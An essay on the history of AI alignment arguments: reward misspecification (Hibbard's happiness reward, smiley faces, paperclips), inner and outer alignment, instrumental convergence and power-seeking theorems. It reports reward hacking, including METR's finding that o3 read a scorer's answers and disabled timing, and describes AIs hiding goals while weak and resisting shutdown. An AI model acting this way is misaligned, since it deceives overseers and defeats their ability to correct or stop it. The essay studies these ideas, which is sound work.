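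Here the machine kills people deliberately, though it still doesn't hate them, so their destruction is no longer a side effect. Yudkowsky mentioned both cases on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* where, according to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*, he said that something very powerful and indifferent to you tends to wipe you out "on purpose or as a side effect". The deliberate version does not follow as easily as Soares suggested. To prevent a rival, the AI would only have to take away people's advanced computers and the factories that make them, and people lived without either until the twentieth century. It would then have to watch people indefinitely, and an indifferent machine would compare the resources needed for that with the resources needed to kill them.

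## Goals that miss their target: smiling faces and paperclips

The indifference argument assumes an AI whose final goals give people no weight. Hardly anyone would build such a machine on purpose, so the argument needs an account of how makers who want an AI to care about people could fail. A goal might give the right result in every case its makers have seen, but be easiest to satisfy with something worthless. SL4 subscribers argued about this in May 2003, after Hibbard, the computer scientist from Wisconsin, proposed building AIs that want people to be happy.

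### Hibbard's proposal

The dispute began with politics. On 9 May, Hibbard (2003) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that the Singularity Institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He expected companies to define these words in terms of profit, and governments in terms of political and military power, unless a public movement forced them to build AIs that served everyone.

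Yudkowsky admitted the next day that his theory was incomplete, but he feared mistakes more than selfishness. "The scary part is someone getting the definitions *wrong*," he wrote. He thought people who fought over an AI's values were only fighting over who got to commit suicide, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said".

Hibbard's own plan used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. On 11 May he suggested that an AI should start with rewards for "simple measures of human happiness" and work out the rest as it learned. He compared the AI to a baby, who at first likes only warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and comes to love its mother through them.

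Durant Schoon, another subscriber, asked why this development would go the right way. He warned that an AI that didn't really understand why its values were good might send out "bliss-bots", tiny machines that alter people's brain chemistry to keep them happy. He also thought of happiness as a signal that a person has achieved a goal, not as the goal itself. Hibbard answered on 16 May that drugs give only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent AI would learn this. His answer addresses drugs that wear off or ruin people's lives, but not a treatment that keeps people happy until they die.

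Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make AI safer. Hibbard offered a draft on the morning of 29 May. It would cover any machine that learns and exceeds a certain speed, which he guessed at 10^15 operations per second. The machine's only initial reward would have to be "human happiness". A second program would measure this happiness by recognising it in people's faces, voices and body language. Experts in human behaviour would train this program by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people how to label new ones.

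### The mannequins

Yudkowsky replied about an hour and a half later. He objected that a euphoric drug would satisfy this reward, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard quoted this objection the next day.

The AI would score more points by making mannequins than by making people happy. Suppose the recognition program gives one point for each happy face and voice it detects, and a mannequin weighing a microgram is enough to trigger it. A contented person weighing 70 kilograms earns the AI one point. Mannequins never get hungry or sad, and the same 70 kilograms of matter would make 70 billion of them.

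Yudkowsky added that the design would seem to work at first, and he called the flaw "a nice, invisible, silent kill". While the AI was weak, it couldn't build mannequins, so it could earn points only by making people happy. It would also behave well for as long as it calculated that it would lose a fight with its makers. Its behaviour therefore wouldn't show them whether it cared about them or was waiting until it could win.

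Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, not an intelligence. He thought an intelligent mind would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. The model would connect happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and addiction. Using himself as an example, he said he was motivated by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice. He called this a simple value, yet it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

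The example helps Hibbard's case less than he thought. With a perfect model of the world, he would know that the tape recording would produce the sound without his wife. He would reject it because he wants his wife, so the sound can't be all he values. An AI rewarded only for the sound would make the same prediction but have no reason to object to the tape.

Hibbard could answer that his love began with simple rewards and grew into something more, as the baby's does. That may be true of people, and it would mean that a learner can end up with a better goal than its rewards describe, but it could presumably end up with a worse one too. Schoon had asked him why an AI's values would grow in the direction a child's do, and Hibbard gave no reason.

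Three days earlier, Hibbard had written that "Values and intelligence are independent," in answer to the objection that an AI devoted to human happiness could be no cleverer than humans. He needed them to be independent so that unlimited intelligence could serve a simple value. But if they are, a better model of the world would help an AI find the mannequins sooner without changing its goal.

Yudkowsky also wrote that if he favored regulation, he would prohibit Hibbard's design as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that a ban on reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence. He has turned out to be largely right about the method's importance, because the leading developers now use reinforcement learning to train their models.

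### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiling faces in the draft chapter he circulated in 2006, which also contains his sentence about atoms. He quoted a 2001 article in which Hibbard proposed machines whose innate emotion would be love for all humans. Engineers would first have simple machines learn to recognise happiness, then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more powerful ones. If such a machine were superintelligent, Yudkowsky asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

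Hibbard objected on 5 June that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognition better than any human's, and it would "certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the AI was both clever enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face. People usually remember this argument as his answer to the mannequins, but in 2003 he had not yet put it this way and had relied on the AI's model of the world.

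Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. In a message that Hibbard answered on 15 June, he pointed out that this is trivial, since any two different pictures, even two photographs of the same smiling woman, are different strings of ones and zeros. The important question is which pictures the AI counts as examples of the thing it wants, and the pictures themselves don't determine that.

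The examples can leave this open. Suppose the recognition program checks only whether an object has a mouth that curves upwards, whether it is alive, and whether it is life-sized. These three yes-or-no answers give eight kinds of object, and the trainers show the program three of them: smiling people, frowning people and cars.

| Object | Mouth curves up | Alive | Life-sized | In the training examples | Label the trainers want | Label under the rule "mouth curves up" |
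|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Happy | Happy |
| Frowning person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not happy | Not happy |
| Car | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not happy | Not happy |
| Smiling statue | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not happy | Happy |
| Molecular smiley | Yes | No | No | No | Not happy | Happy |

A rule could count each of the five kinds that the program has never seen as happy or not happy, so 2^5 = 32 different rules fit the training examples perfectly. Half of them count a molecular smiley as happy. A million more photographs of smiling people, frowning people and cars would not eliminate any of the 32 rules, because the program has already seen those kinds.

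A learning program has some built-in preference among these rules, often for simpler ones. Here a preference for simplicity favors the wrong rule, because "mouth curves up" is the only rule that fits the examples using a single question. The rule the trainers want needs at least two.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, counted the possible rules for classifying real pictures. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule can include or exclude each image, which makes 2 to the power of 2^65,536 possible rules. No set of examples comes close to excluding all the wrong ones. The learner's preferences among rules must exclude nearly all of them, and the makers succeed only if those preferences match their own.

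He illustrated this with a story about a US Army project to find camouflaged tanks, which he had heard in several versions and could never trace to a source. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly classified all of another 100 photographs, which they had held back for testing. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

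The story may be a legend, and Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. But the check in the story is standard, and it has a real weakness. The researchers tested the network on photographs they had kept back, which came from the same days as the ones they had trained it on. That test could reveal that a network had merely memorised its examples, but not that it had learned the wrong distinction from them.

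Yudkowsky had explained on 6 June 2006 why later correction might not help either. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with smileys, so nobody has occasion to tell it that they don't count. Once it can, the smiling faces it creates far outnumber its makers' frowns.

### Agreement among humans

Hibbard's best reply was that people also learn words from a limited number of examples, yet agree almost unanimously about what counts as a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI will learn to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He accepted that Yudkowsky's wording, that an AI should "classify in the same way humans do", was better than his own.

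This has held up well as a prediction about what AIs can learn. A present-day language model will answer that a microscopic smiley is not a happy person, though its developers probably didn't train it on that specific case. It learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains far more of the human consensus than photographs of faces do.

On 6 June, however, Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that the superintelligence would know "That's not what we really mean." As Bostrom had told him in 1998, the AI would also need a reason to care.

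By then Hibbard had a design that was supposed to provide one. In a 2004 paper, he had replaced the hard-wired recognition with two sets of learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the people it currently recognised. The other would learn how to act, rewarded by happiness as the first set defined it. He now rejected hard-wiring, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article.

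Yudkowsky saw no important difference. He wrote that an AI rewarded for human agreement could make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" The design is also circular, because the AI learns what a human is from the agreement of whatever it already takes to be human, so a mistake can confirm itself. If it ever counted nine billion agreeable mannequins as human, they would outvote the eight billion people.

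This would not happen if the AI started with a correct idea of a human and wanted to keep it correct. Having people keep correcting the AI also improves on a fixed reward, as long as they still can. Hibbard's 2004 design is therefore safer than his 2001 one while the AI is too weak to manufacture its own approval, but perhaps no safer afterwards.

### The error Hibbard admitted

On 7 June Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the plan, and listed six conditions for it. The AI would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human and keep relearning how. It would have good models of what makes each person happy in the long run and of how people affect one another. It would average people's happiness, so that it gained nothing by adding more people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also count the dead as maximally unhappy.

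That last condition is meant to stop the AI from raising the average by killing unhappy people. Suppose three villagers have happiness scores of 3, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, for an average of 6. If the AI kills the unhappiest, the average of the other two is 7.5. If the dead man counts as 0, the average of all three falls to 5, and the AI has no reason to kill him. But the AI could still alter the villagers' brains, if it were able to, so that all three score 10 whatever happens to them. The average would then be 10, and none of the six conditions rules this out.

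Robin Lee Powell made this objection on SL4 the same day, saying that the AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that nobody would think these people had "long-term life satisfaction", since they would not be active, in love or doing meaningful work, and that the AI would agree. He asked why it would do something to people that Powell could plainly see they didn't want. "Because *I* care about what people say they want," Powell answered, whereas the AI cared only about what made them happy.

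Hibbard had a good reply to the crude case, in which people lie about in a stupor, but none to a subtler one. The AI could spend years finding a discontented villager a loving partner, good friends and work that suits him. Or it could adjust his brain so that he is sincerely satisfied, for life, with one friend and a job cleaning solar panels. The second method would take less effort, and he would still be active, sociable and employed.

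Six years later, Hibbard (2012) conceded this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, writing that his AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He noted that Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, had described the general problem in a 2005 book, as had Daniel Dewey in a later paper. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, but called it "moot" now that he had admitted "the true error".

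The AI that makes smileys counts things that are not happy people, whereas the one that modifies the villagers counts only real people who really are satisfied, so even perfect recognition would not prevent the second error. Still, Hibbard's opponents had described something close to this second error from the start. Schoon's bliss-bots alter people to make them happy, and Yudkowsky mentioned a drug before the mannequins in the sentence that introduced them. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also supposed that Hibbard had taught an AI precisely what a human smile is, and argued that it would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

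Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would not mistake a smiley for a person, and that Yudkowsky's example invited readers to think it would. He was also right to ask for an attack on the best version of his plan, but Yudkowsky declined to make one and dismissed the six conditions as deckchairs on the *Titanic*. Yudkowsky was right that a machine can know what people mean without pursuing it, and that good behaviour while the machine is weak is poor evidence about what it will do later. He didn't prove that every reward-based design must fail. A reader of *Magical Categories* sharpened the point about early good behaviour by arguing that an AI seeking as many smiles as possible would behave well mainly to deceive its programmers, because the few smiles they gave it would be trivial beside the number it could manufacture later.

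### Paperclips

On 11 March 2003, two months before the mannequins, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list about a class of AIs with "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He called them "hostile AIs", although a machine whose only goal is making paperclips has no feelings about people. Later in the thread he described a theoretical design of Hutter's as both unalterably hostile and nonsentient. So he was using "hostile" for what a machine would do to people, not for its attitude to them. Counting the word "hostile" in the archives to measure the fear of malicious machines would therefore include some references to indifferent ones.

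Bostrom used paperclips as an example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used them to show that an AI need not have humanlike motives. He thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. Later, when listing the risks, he wrote that a well-meaning team building a superintelligence might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system" and create a machine that could turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

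In Bostrom's paper, nobody orders the AI to make paperclips. The only factories are those the AI later builds, and Bostrom did not say what the programmers had been trying to achieve. Many people now know a different story, in which a company tells an AI to make paperclips and it carries out the order too thoroughly. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 profile of Bostrom, gives a similar version, saying that he imagined an AI with the task of improving a paperclip factory's output.

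The paperclip example is clearer than the smiling faces because paperclips have less connection with what people value, so the example is less likely to suggest that the AI has nearly understood its goal and will eventually get it right. Keith Henson nevertheless suggested on SL4 that a paperclip-making AI might think about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and finally reconsider whether papers need to be held together at all. Yudkowsky replied on 15 February 2004, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson's AI had a person's reasons for wanting paperclips, whereas an AI that wants them for their own sake has no use for a better way of holding papers together.

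### Two ways to get the wrong goal

The familiar story and the one Yudkowsky says he intended differ in where the goal comes from. Suppose people in a valley build a machine to keep their village supplied with water. They reward it for the amount of water behind a dam, and it floods the village to store more. It pursues the goal they rewarded, but that goal isn't what they intended. AI researchers call this a failure of outer alignment.

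Now suppose they choose the reward perfectly, so that the machine earns it only when every household has the water it needs. Throughout training, the households have water whenever the gauge on the dam reads "full". The machine develops the goal of keeping the gauge at "full", and it jams the needle as soon as nobody is watching. This is a failure of inner alignment, in which training produces a goal that nobody chose. An AI that rewrites its own code might also arrive at an unintended goal, as de Garis expected of his artilects.

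In the first case the villagers need a better reward. In the second the reward was already right, so they would have to find out what goal the machine had learned, or train it in situations where the gauge doesn't match the water supply.

Hibbard's 2001 plan could fail in both ways at once. Even if the experts labeled every photograph correctly, training might unintentionally teach the recognition program "mouth curves up". The engineers would then install that program as the reward of a more powerful AI, which would faithfully pursue the wrong goal. The error he admitted in 2012 was purely one of specification, because he had specified satisfaction but not how the AI was allowed to bring it about.

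According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the paperclips to illustrate the second kind of failure, in which the makers give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. In December 2018 he described a superintelligence whose goal seems "randomly-rolled" to us and which happens to get the most value per gram from tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. The new name, "squiggle maximizer", is an attempt to stop people from thinking of actual paperclips.

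His surviving wording from 2003 neither confirms nor contradicts this. The passage about an infinite number of paperclips gives the AI's goal but not the goal's origin. In the SL4 post of February 2004, he wrote that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds more like a warning about a goal somebody installs. In May 2003 he was worried about wrong definitions, which are the first kind of failure. He was also worried about a machine that does "not hear" what its makers thought they had said, which could be either kind. He may well have had both in mind and not yet distinguished them.

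Readers usually take Bostrom's "big mistake in designing its goal system" to mean the first kind of failure, and his warning a few lines later that we should be careful what we wish for supports that reading. But a design mistake could also let the wrong goal develop. Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit, clearly identified top goal. The second kind of failure would be easier to notice in such a machine, if anyone knew how to build one. He also repeated his 1999 suggestion that the machine could help work out what its makers really intended, which would mainly remedy the first kind.

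### Who thought of it first

Yudkowsky's post of March 2003 is the earliest known use of the example, but it is unclear who invented it. Bostrom seems to have presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August, and to have put it on his website within days. Authors normally finish conference papers months in advance, so he could have written the paperclip passage before or after March. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cited Yudkowsky for the idea of friendliness and for an experiment on confining an AI, but nobody for the paperclips.

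Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. He remembers writing a fuller and earlier message about losing control of an AI's goals and ending up with tiny paperclip-shaped molecules. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without success. An older version of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* page traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003, but a later version credits Yudkowsky alone. If the idea did first come up in conversation, there may be no record of it.

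### Cheating on the test

Developers now see a mild form of the problem in ordinary software work, called reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave OpenAI's o3, then one of the most capable public models, programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring, and checked the results for cheating.

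When asked to make a program run faster, o3 instead wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer the scorer had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled part of the system that measured the time. METR found this kind of cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, where o3 could generally read the scoring code, it cheated in about 30 per cent of runs, including every run of one task.

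METR also asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its behaviour was what the user had intended. It answered no all ten times. Hibbard had expected that a mind clever enough to exploit a measure would also recognise what people meant by it. o3 did recognise it, but cheated anyway, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. The answers are imperfect evidence of what o3 understood while it was working, because METR asked afterwards, and a model may have learned to disown cheating whenever a user brings it up.

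The results also don't show which kind of failure this was. OpenAI may have trained o3 on tests that it could pass by cheating, in which case the reward was wrong and the model learned what it was rewarded for. Or the tests may have been sound, and o3 may have picked up a general habit of chasing scores even though its developers never rewarded that habit directly. Someone would need to examine the training as well as the finished model to tell which happened.

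## Instrumental convergence: what was stated before 2005 and what came later

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. It is supposed to explain why almost any wrong goal in a machine would put people at risk. Without it, a wrong goal is not necessarily dangerous, since a machine that wants a water gauge to read "full" might jam the needle and do nothing more. Bostrom named the claim in 2012, but *Creating Friendly AI*, the book-length design document that Yudkowsky put online in June 2001, already has a section called "Convergent Subgoals". Posters on the Extropians list had stated most of that section's contents by the end of 2000.

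### Survival

Den Otter made the earliest clear statement about survival, in the thread where Bostrom presented RatioBot. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 24 February 1999, den Otter called survival "the prerequisite" for all other actions and concluded that people should value it above everything else. Yudkowsky objected that, by that reasoning, Newton should have dropped physics for alchemy. Den Otter replied that Newton would have aimed his science at extending life, and that any goal is "useless [to you] once you're dead".

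Den Otter was advising people on what to want. The advice is doubtful, since parents who buy life insurance want something they won't be alive to enjoy. The instrumental argument is instead that an agent, whatever its goal, has a reason to stay alive if it can do more for that goal alive than dead. Den Otter came closer to this argument in the summer, when he called survival an "auxiliary goal" that must always be included, and named knowledge and influence as two more.

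On 1 August Yudkowsky restated den Otter's claim as "For all goals G: Survival is a subgoal of G". His counterexample was someone who wants to maximise human pleasure and might sensibly die in a raid on the headquarters of a movement that opposes pleasure machines. He wrote that den Otter had only established survival as "an interim subgoal of most goals". This is the modern thesis about self-preservation, including its main qualification. Yudkowsky meant it as an objection, because den Otter had moved from "most goals" to "all goals" and then treated survival as an end in itself.

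Seven weeks later, den Otter argued that a superintelligence would have to keep some self-preservation, because "You need to be alive to do things." Yudkowsky answered on 18 September with the example of an AI whose goal is to survive long enough to upload den Otter and then commit suicide.

Neither man's argument depended on instinct. In November 1996 Yudkowsky expected any Power to erase the instincts evolution gave humans. A machine with no fear of death would still have a reason to stop people switching it off before it finished its task.

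### Keeping the same goal

In August 1996 Anders Sandberg thought it would be very hard to give an AI preassigned goals, because a flexible or evolving AI would probably change them. In February 1999 Bostrom argued instead that a being doesn't want to change its fundamental values.

That August Yudkowsky worked out what this implies for survival. He wrote the subgoal as a line of code, "increase(power(entity e: e.goal == me.goal))", which means increasing the power of any entity that shares one's goal. A machine that wants clean water for the valley loses nothing if an equally capable machine with the same goal replaces it. *Creating Friendly AI* says that an entity newly arrived from the star Aldebaran will do just as well if it shares the AI's goals, and that personal survival is only a simple way to ensure that something with those goals exists. Bostrom agreed in 2012 that keeping its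 goals can matter more to a program than surviving, because programs can switch bodies and make exact copies of themselves.

Yudkowsky listed "Preserving the current supergoal content" among the convergent subgoals that designers should avoid. An AI that treats its goals as correct by definition has a motive to resist anyone who tries to change them, including a programmer correcting a mistake. He wanted the AI to regard its stated goals as possibly wrong or incomplete, so it would try to make them more accurate instead of protecting their current wording.

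In 2003, Bostrom saw the same tendency as a protection. He argued that someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. Both men were right about the case they had in mind, but the tendency also protects bad goals, so it helps only if the makers choose the right goal the first time.

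### Resources and self-improvement

Clemmensen had already covered both in his 1996 posts about side effects, where he expected a superintelligence with almost any goal to want more intelligence and more computing capacity.

Others approached the subject through competition for resources. In February 1997 Lee Daniel Crocker wrote that other complex beings would use resources at his expense if they could, so he had better learn to defend himself. Yudkowsky replied that the logical thing for a Power to do would then be "to stomp on you before you stomped back". Den Otter later turned this into an argument about all superintelligences. *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky 2000) summarises the argument as claiming that every goal requires survival and that humans could become superintelligent and compete for resources, so any superintelligence will see them as threats.

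Yudkowsky answered that a machine can survive, and even stay ahead, without taking everything. If one of its goals is for all humans to have the opportunity to be all they can be, monopolising resources would defeat that goal. This is a good answer for a machine with that goal, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from one without it.

Den Otter made his most general statement in the September 1999 exchange: "Having control increases the chances of achieving your goals, whatever they may be." He was explaining why he would rather upload himself than trust an AI, but the reason applies equally to the AI.

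*Frontiers of Friendly AI*, an Extropians post of September 2000, already calls self-enhancement a "standard subgoal". By June 2001 Yudkowsky had a general account. He wrote that some subgoals "will pop up even if not designed", and that the most obvious is becoming more effective. He listed self-enhancement and curiosity among the convergent subgoals that designers could use, since a Friendly AI would need them too. Among those to avoid, he listed destroying human bodies to make "computronium", matter arranged for computing. He conceded that the extra benefit to the machine might be extremely small, but thought a machine whose goals took no account of how matter is currently arranged would still seek it.

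Yudkowsky also set limits on the claim. A machine that can permanently complete its goal has no reason to preserve itself afterwards, and a machine designed to destroy itself will not try to survive. He concluded that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI", because a subgoal cannot override the goal it serves, so a machine whose goal is human flourishing won't kill people to get more computers.

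The danger is therefore that designers will fail to give the machine that goal, and they could not compensate by controlling its methods. In September 2000 Yudkowsky had told the Extropians that past a certain level of intelligence "you can tell the AI what to do, but not how to do it".

### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

*Creating Friendly AI* illustrates the danger with an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. To get enough computing power, the AI converts the whole solar system, including people, into computronium. Yudkowsky wrote in the glossary that he recalled first hearing this version from Marvin Minsky, in slightly different words.

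Bostrom told the story in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He left the mathematical problem unnamed and added that the AI kills the person who asked the question. He referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's book for more analysis but did not mention Minsky.

The evidence that Minsky invented the example is thin. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a later wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also credit him in their standard AI textbook, with a version in which the machine takes over the resources of the Earth. Minsky (1984) published a similar warning, though without a mathematical problem, in an epilogue to Vinge's *True Names*. He wrote that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents. He thought the slightest careless mistake could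 lead programs that make themselves more powerful "to place their goals ahead of ours".

Yudkowsky and Bostrom also emphasized different things in the story. Bostrom used it to illustrate what happens when makers mistakenly turn a subgoal into a supergoal. The proof becomes the machine's only goal, although people wanted it for some further reason. Yudkowsky thought that making this mistake with the Riemann hypothesis would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The machine would lose every assumption behind the request, including that somebody must be alive to hear the answer.

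He spent more time on a friendly AI that fails to foresee what its plan will do. He expected such oversights to become rarer as the AI got smarter, because a mind capable of rebuilding the solar system could notice that it was killing people. He expected milder errors of the same kind to turn up in the laboratory first. As a safeguard, the AI could check how many grams of matter a plan would affect and think longer about plans that affected a lot.

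Muehlhauser and Bostrom later used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate convergence itself. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, solving it is one example of the many final goals that would lead a superintelligence to take the resources people depend on.

A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026 without causing a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against the argument, which is about a machine whose sole goal is to find the proof.

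Such a machine might not stop once it had the proof. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could then use more resources to check that there were 32, and then check again. Suppose a machine assigns a 99 per cent probability to its proof being correct, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check removes 0.9 percentage points of doubt and the second 0.09, and the gain never reaches zero. If using matter has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do, it will go on building computers to check its work. Yudkowsky's finished machine had no use for itself because he had defined its goal as one that no later event could undo. A real machine might never be certain that it had finished. But even a small downside to each check would make it stop.

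### Three machines and an off switch

Suppose three machines in the valley have unrelated goals. Each can either let the villagers switch it off tonight or lock them out and take over the power station. The payoffs below are invented.

| Final goal | Payoff if switched off | Payoff if it takes the power station |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate digits of pi | 1 billion digits | 900 billion digits |
| Cure patients | 2,000 cured | 500,000 cured |
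| Translate poems | 300 translated | 80,000 translated |

All three machines take the power station. Each compares only the two numbers in its own row, so it doesn't matter how many poems are worth one patient. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* has a stranger example, an AI that wants to fill as much matter as possible with copies of a setting in its own memory. That AI's plans would probably be much the same as those of an AI that wants paperclips.

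The machines make the same choice because of the assumptions behind the numbers. These are that more progress toward each goal is always better, that electricity helps with every goal, and that nobody will continue a machine's work if it is off. The numbers also depend on the assumptions that the villagers cannot stop the machine and that it gives no weight to their loss of power.

Now suppose the villagers have a better medical machine ready, which will cure 600,000 patients if they switch off the present one. Switching off the present machine now leads to 600,000 cures instead of 2,000, so it no longer resists. Its survival was only a means to its goal, and the replacement will do more for that goal, as in Yudkowsky's line of code.

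The medical machine can do better by trying to take the power station even when it will probably fail. If its chance of success is only one in ten, and the villagers scrap it before it cures anyone if it fails, the original numbers give an expected 0.1 × 500,000 = 50,000 cures from trying. That is still 25 times as many as it expects from giving in. The machine would give in only if it expected more than 50,000 cures after being switched off.

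### What Omohundro and Bostrom added

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the argument a basis in economics in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The abstract was on his website, Self-Aware Systems, by the end of November 2007. He argued that a system able to improve itself would come to behave like the rational agent of economic theory, which has a consistent measure of how good each outcome is. The system would then, he said, protect that measure from tampering, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

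Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off and break into other machines to copy itself. Yudkowsky had presented convergent subgoals as something designers could use or avoid. Omohundro called them "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

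Bostrom thought "drive" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill out tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to. In 2012 he defined a convergent instrumental value as one that raises an agent's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He listed five: preserving itself, keeping its goals, improving its cognition, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

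He noted exceptions. An agent that can consult a reliable expert may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Similarly, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently, after which it needs less of its brain and digests part of it.

Bostrom's main addition was a reason why a machine without rivals would seek more than a modest amount of resources. Once it can build a space probe that copies itself, a single launch could eventually bring in the resources of much of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit from them would justify the launch. A machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for it. But a machine that arrives after others have claimed the resources may have nowhere to expand. He admitted that nobody fully understood how uncertainty about powerful rivals would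 change the argument.

He also warned against trusting a machine just because it currently has reasons to cooperate. A machine that calculates pi will work with people while it expects this to produce more digits, but it will turn on them as soon as it expects more digits from destroying them.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between the states of a simple world, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal agent chooses the moves that bring the most reward over time. Turner and colleagues asked how many reward functions would make it optimal to keep options open.

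For example, suppose a machine must end up in one of three permanent states: switched off, in a workshop or in a library. It can reach the last two only by staying on. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so a machine that maximises its final reward stays on in the other four. With n final states that require staying on and one that doesn't, the share of assignments that favour staying on is n/(n + 1).

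The theorem is more general. Take any reward function R and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. Let N_on be the number of arrangements that make staying on strictly better, and N_off the number that make switching off strictly better. If staying on gives the agent a copy of every option it would have after switching off, and perhaps more, then

N_on ≥ N_off.

Turner and colleagues also defined the power of a state s, roughly as how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals:

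POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E means the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that is permanently off has a power of 1/2. A machine that can still choose among three permanent states has a power of 3/4, because the best of three such numbers averages 3/4.

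The theorem supports the instrumental convergence thesis for optimal agents with goals chosen without favouring any state. Developers don't choose goals that way, and trained models are not optimal. A model may also learn a goal that differs from the reward its developers used. Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as a forecast about trained models.

The workshop example also depends on counting "off" as a single state. After the villagers switch off a machine, the valley can still develop in many ways, and the medical machine's goal favors some of them over others. If there are as many possible futures with the machine off as with it on, counting arrangements gives no reason to expect it to resist.

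### Objections since 2024

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by imagining agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality would make them somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open for later. He found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources. An agent with random desires is as likely to want a world in which it has few resources as one in which it has many.

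One reply is that money, energy and computers are the usual ways to keep choices open, so Gallow's last tendency brings back some of what he excluded. Also, people build machines to get things done, and most of the goals they would choose require resources. But people want machines that stop when told to, so considering chosen goals instead of random ones gives both sides an argument.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler disputed goal preservation in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). Suppose the pi machine gives up its goal at noon and starts translating poems. It calculated pi for as long as that was its goal, so it never failed to pursue a goal it had at the time. They concluded that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

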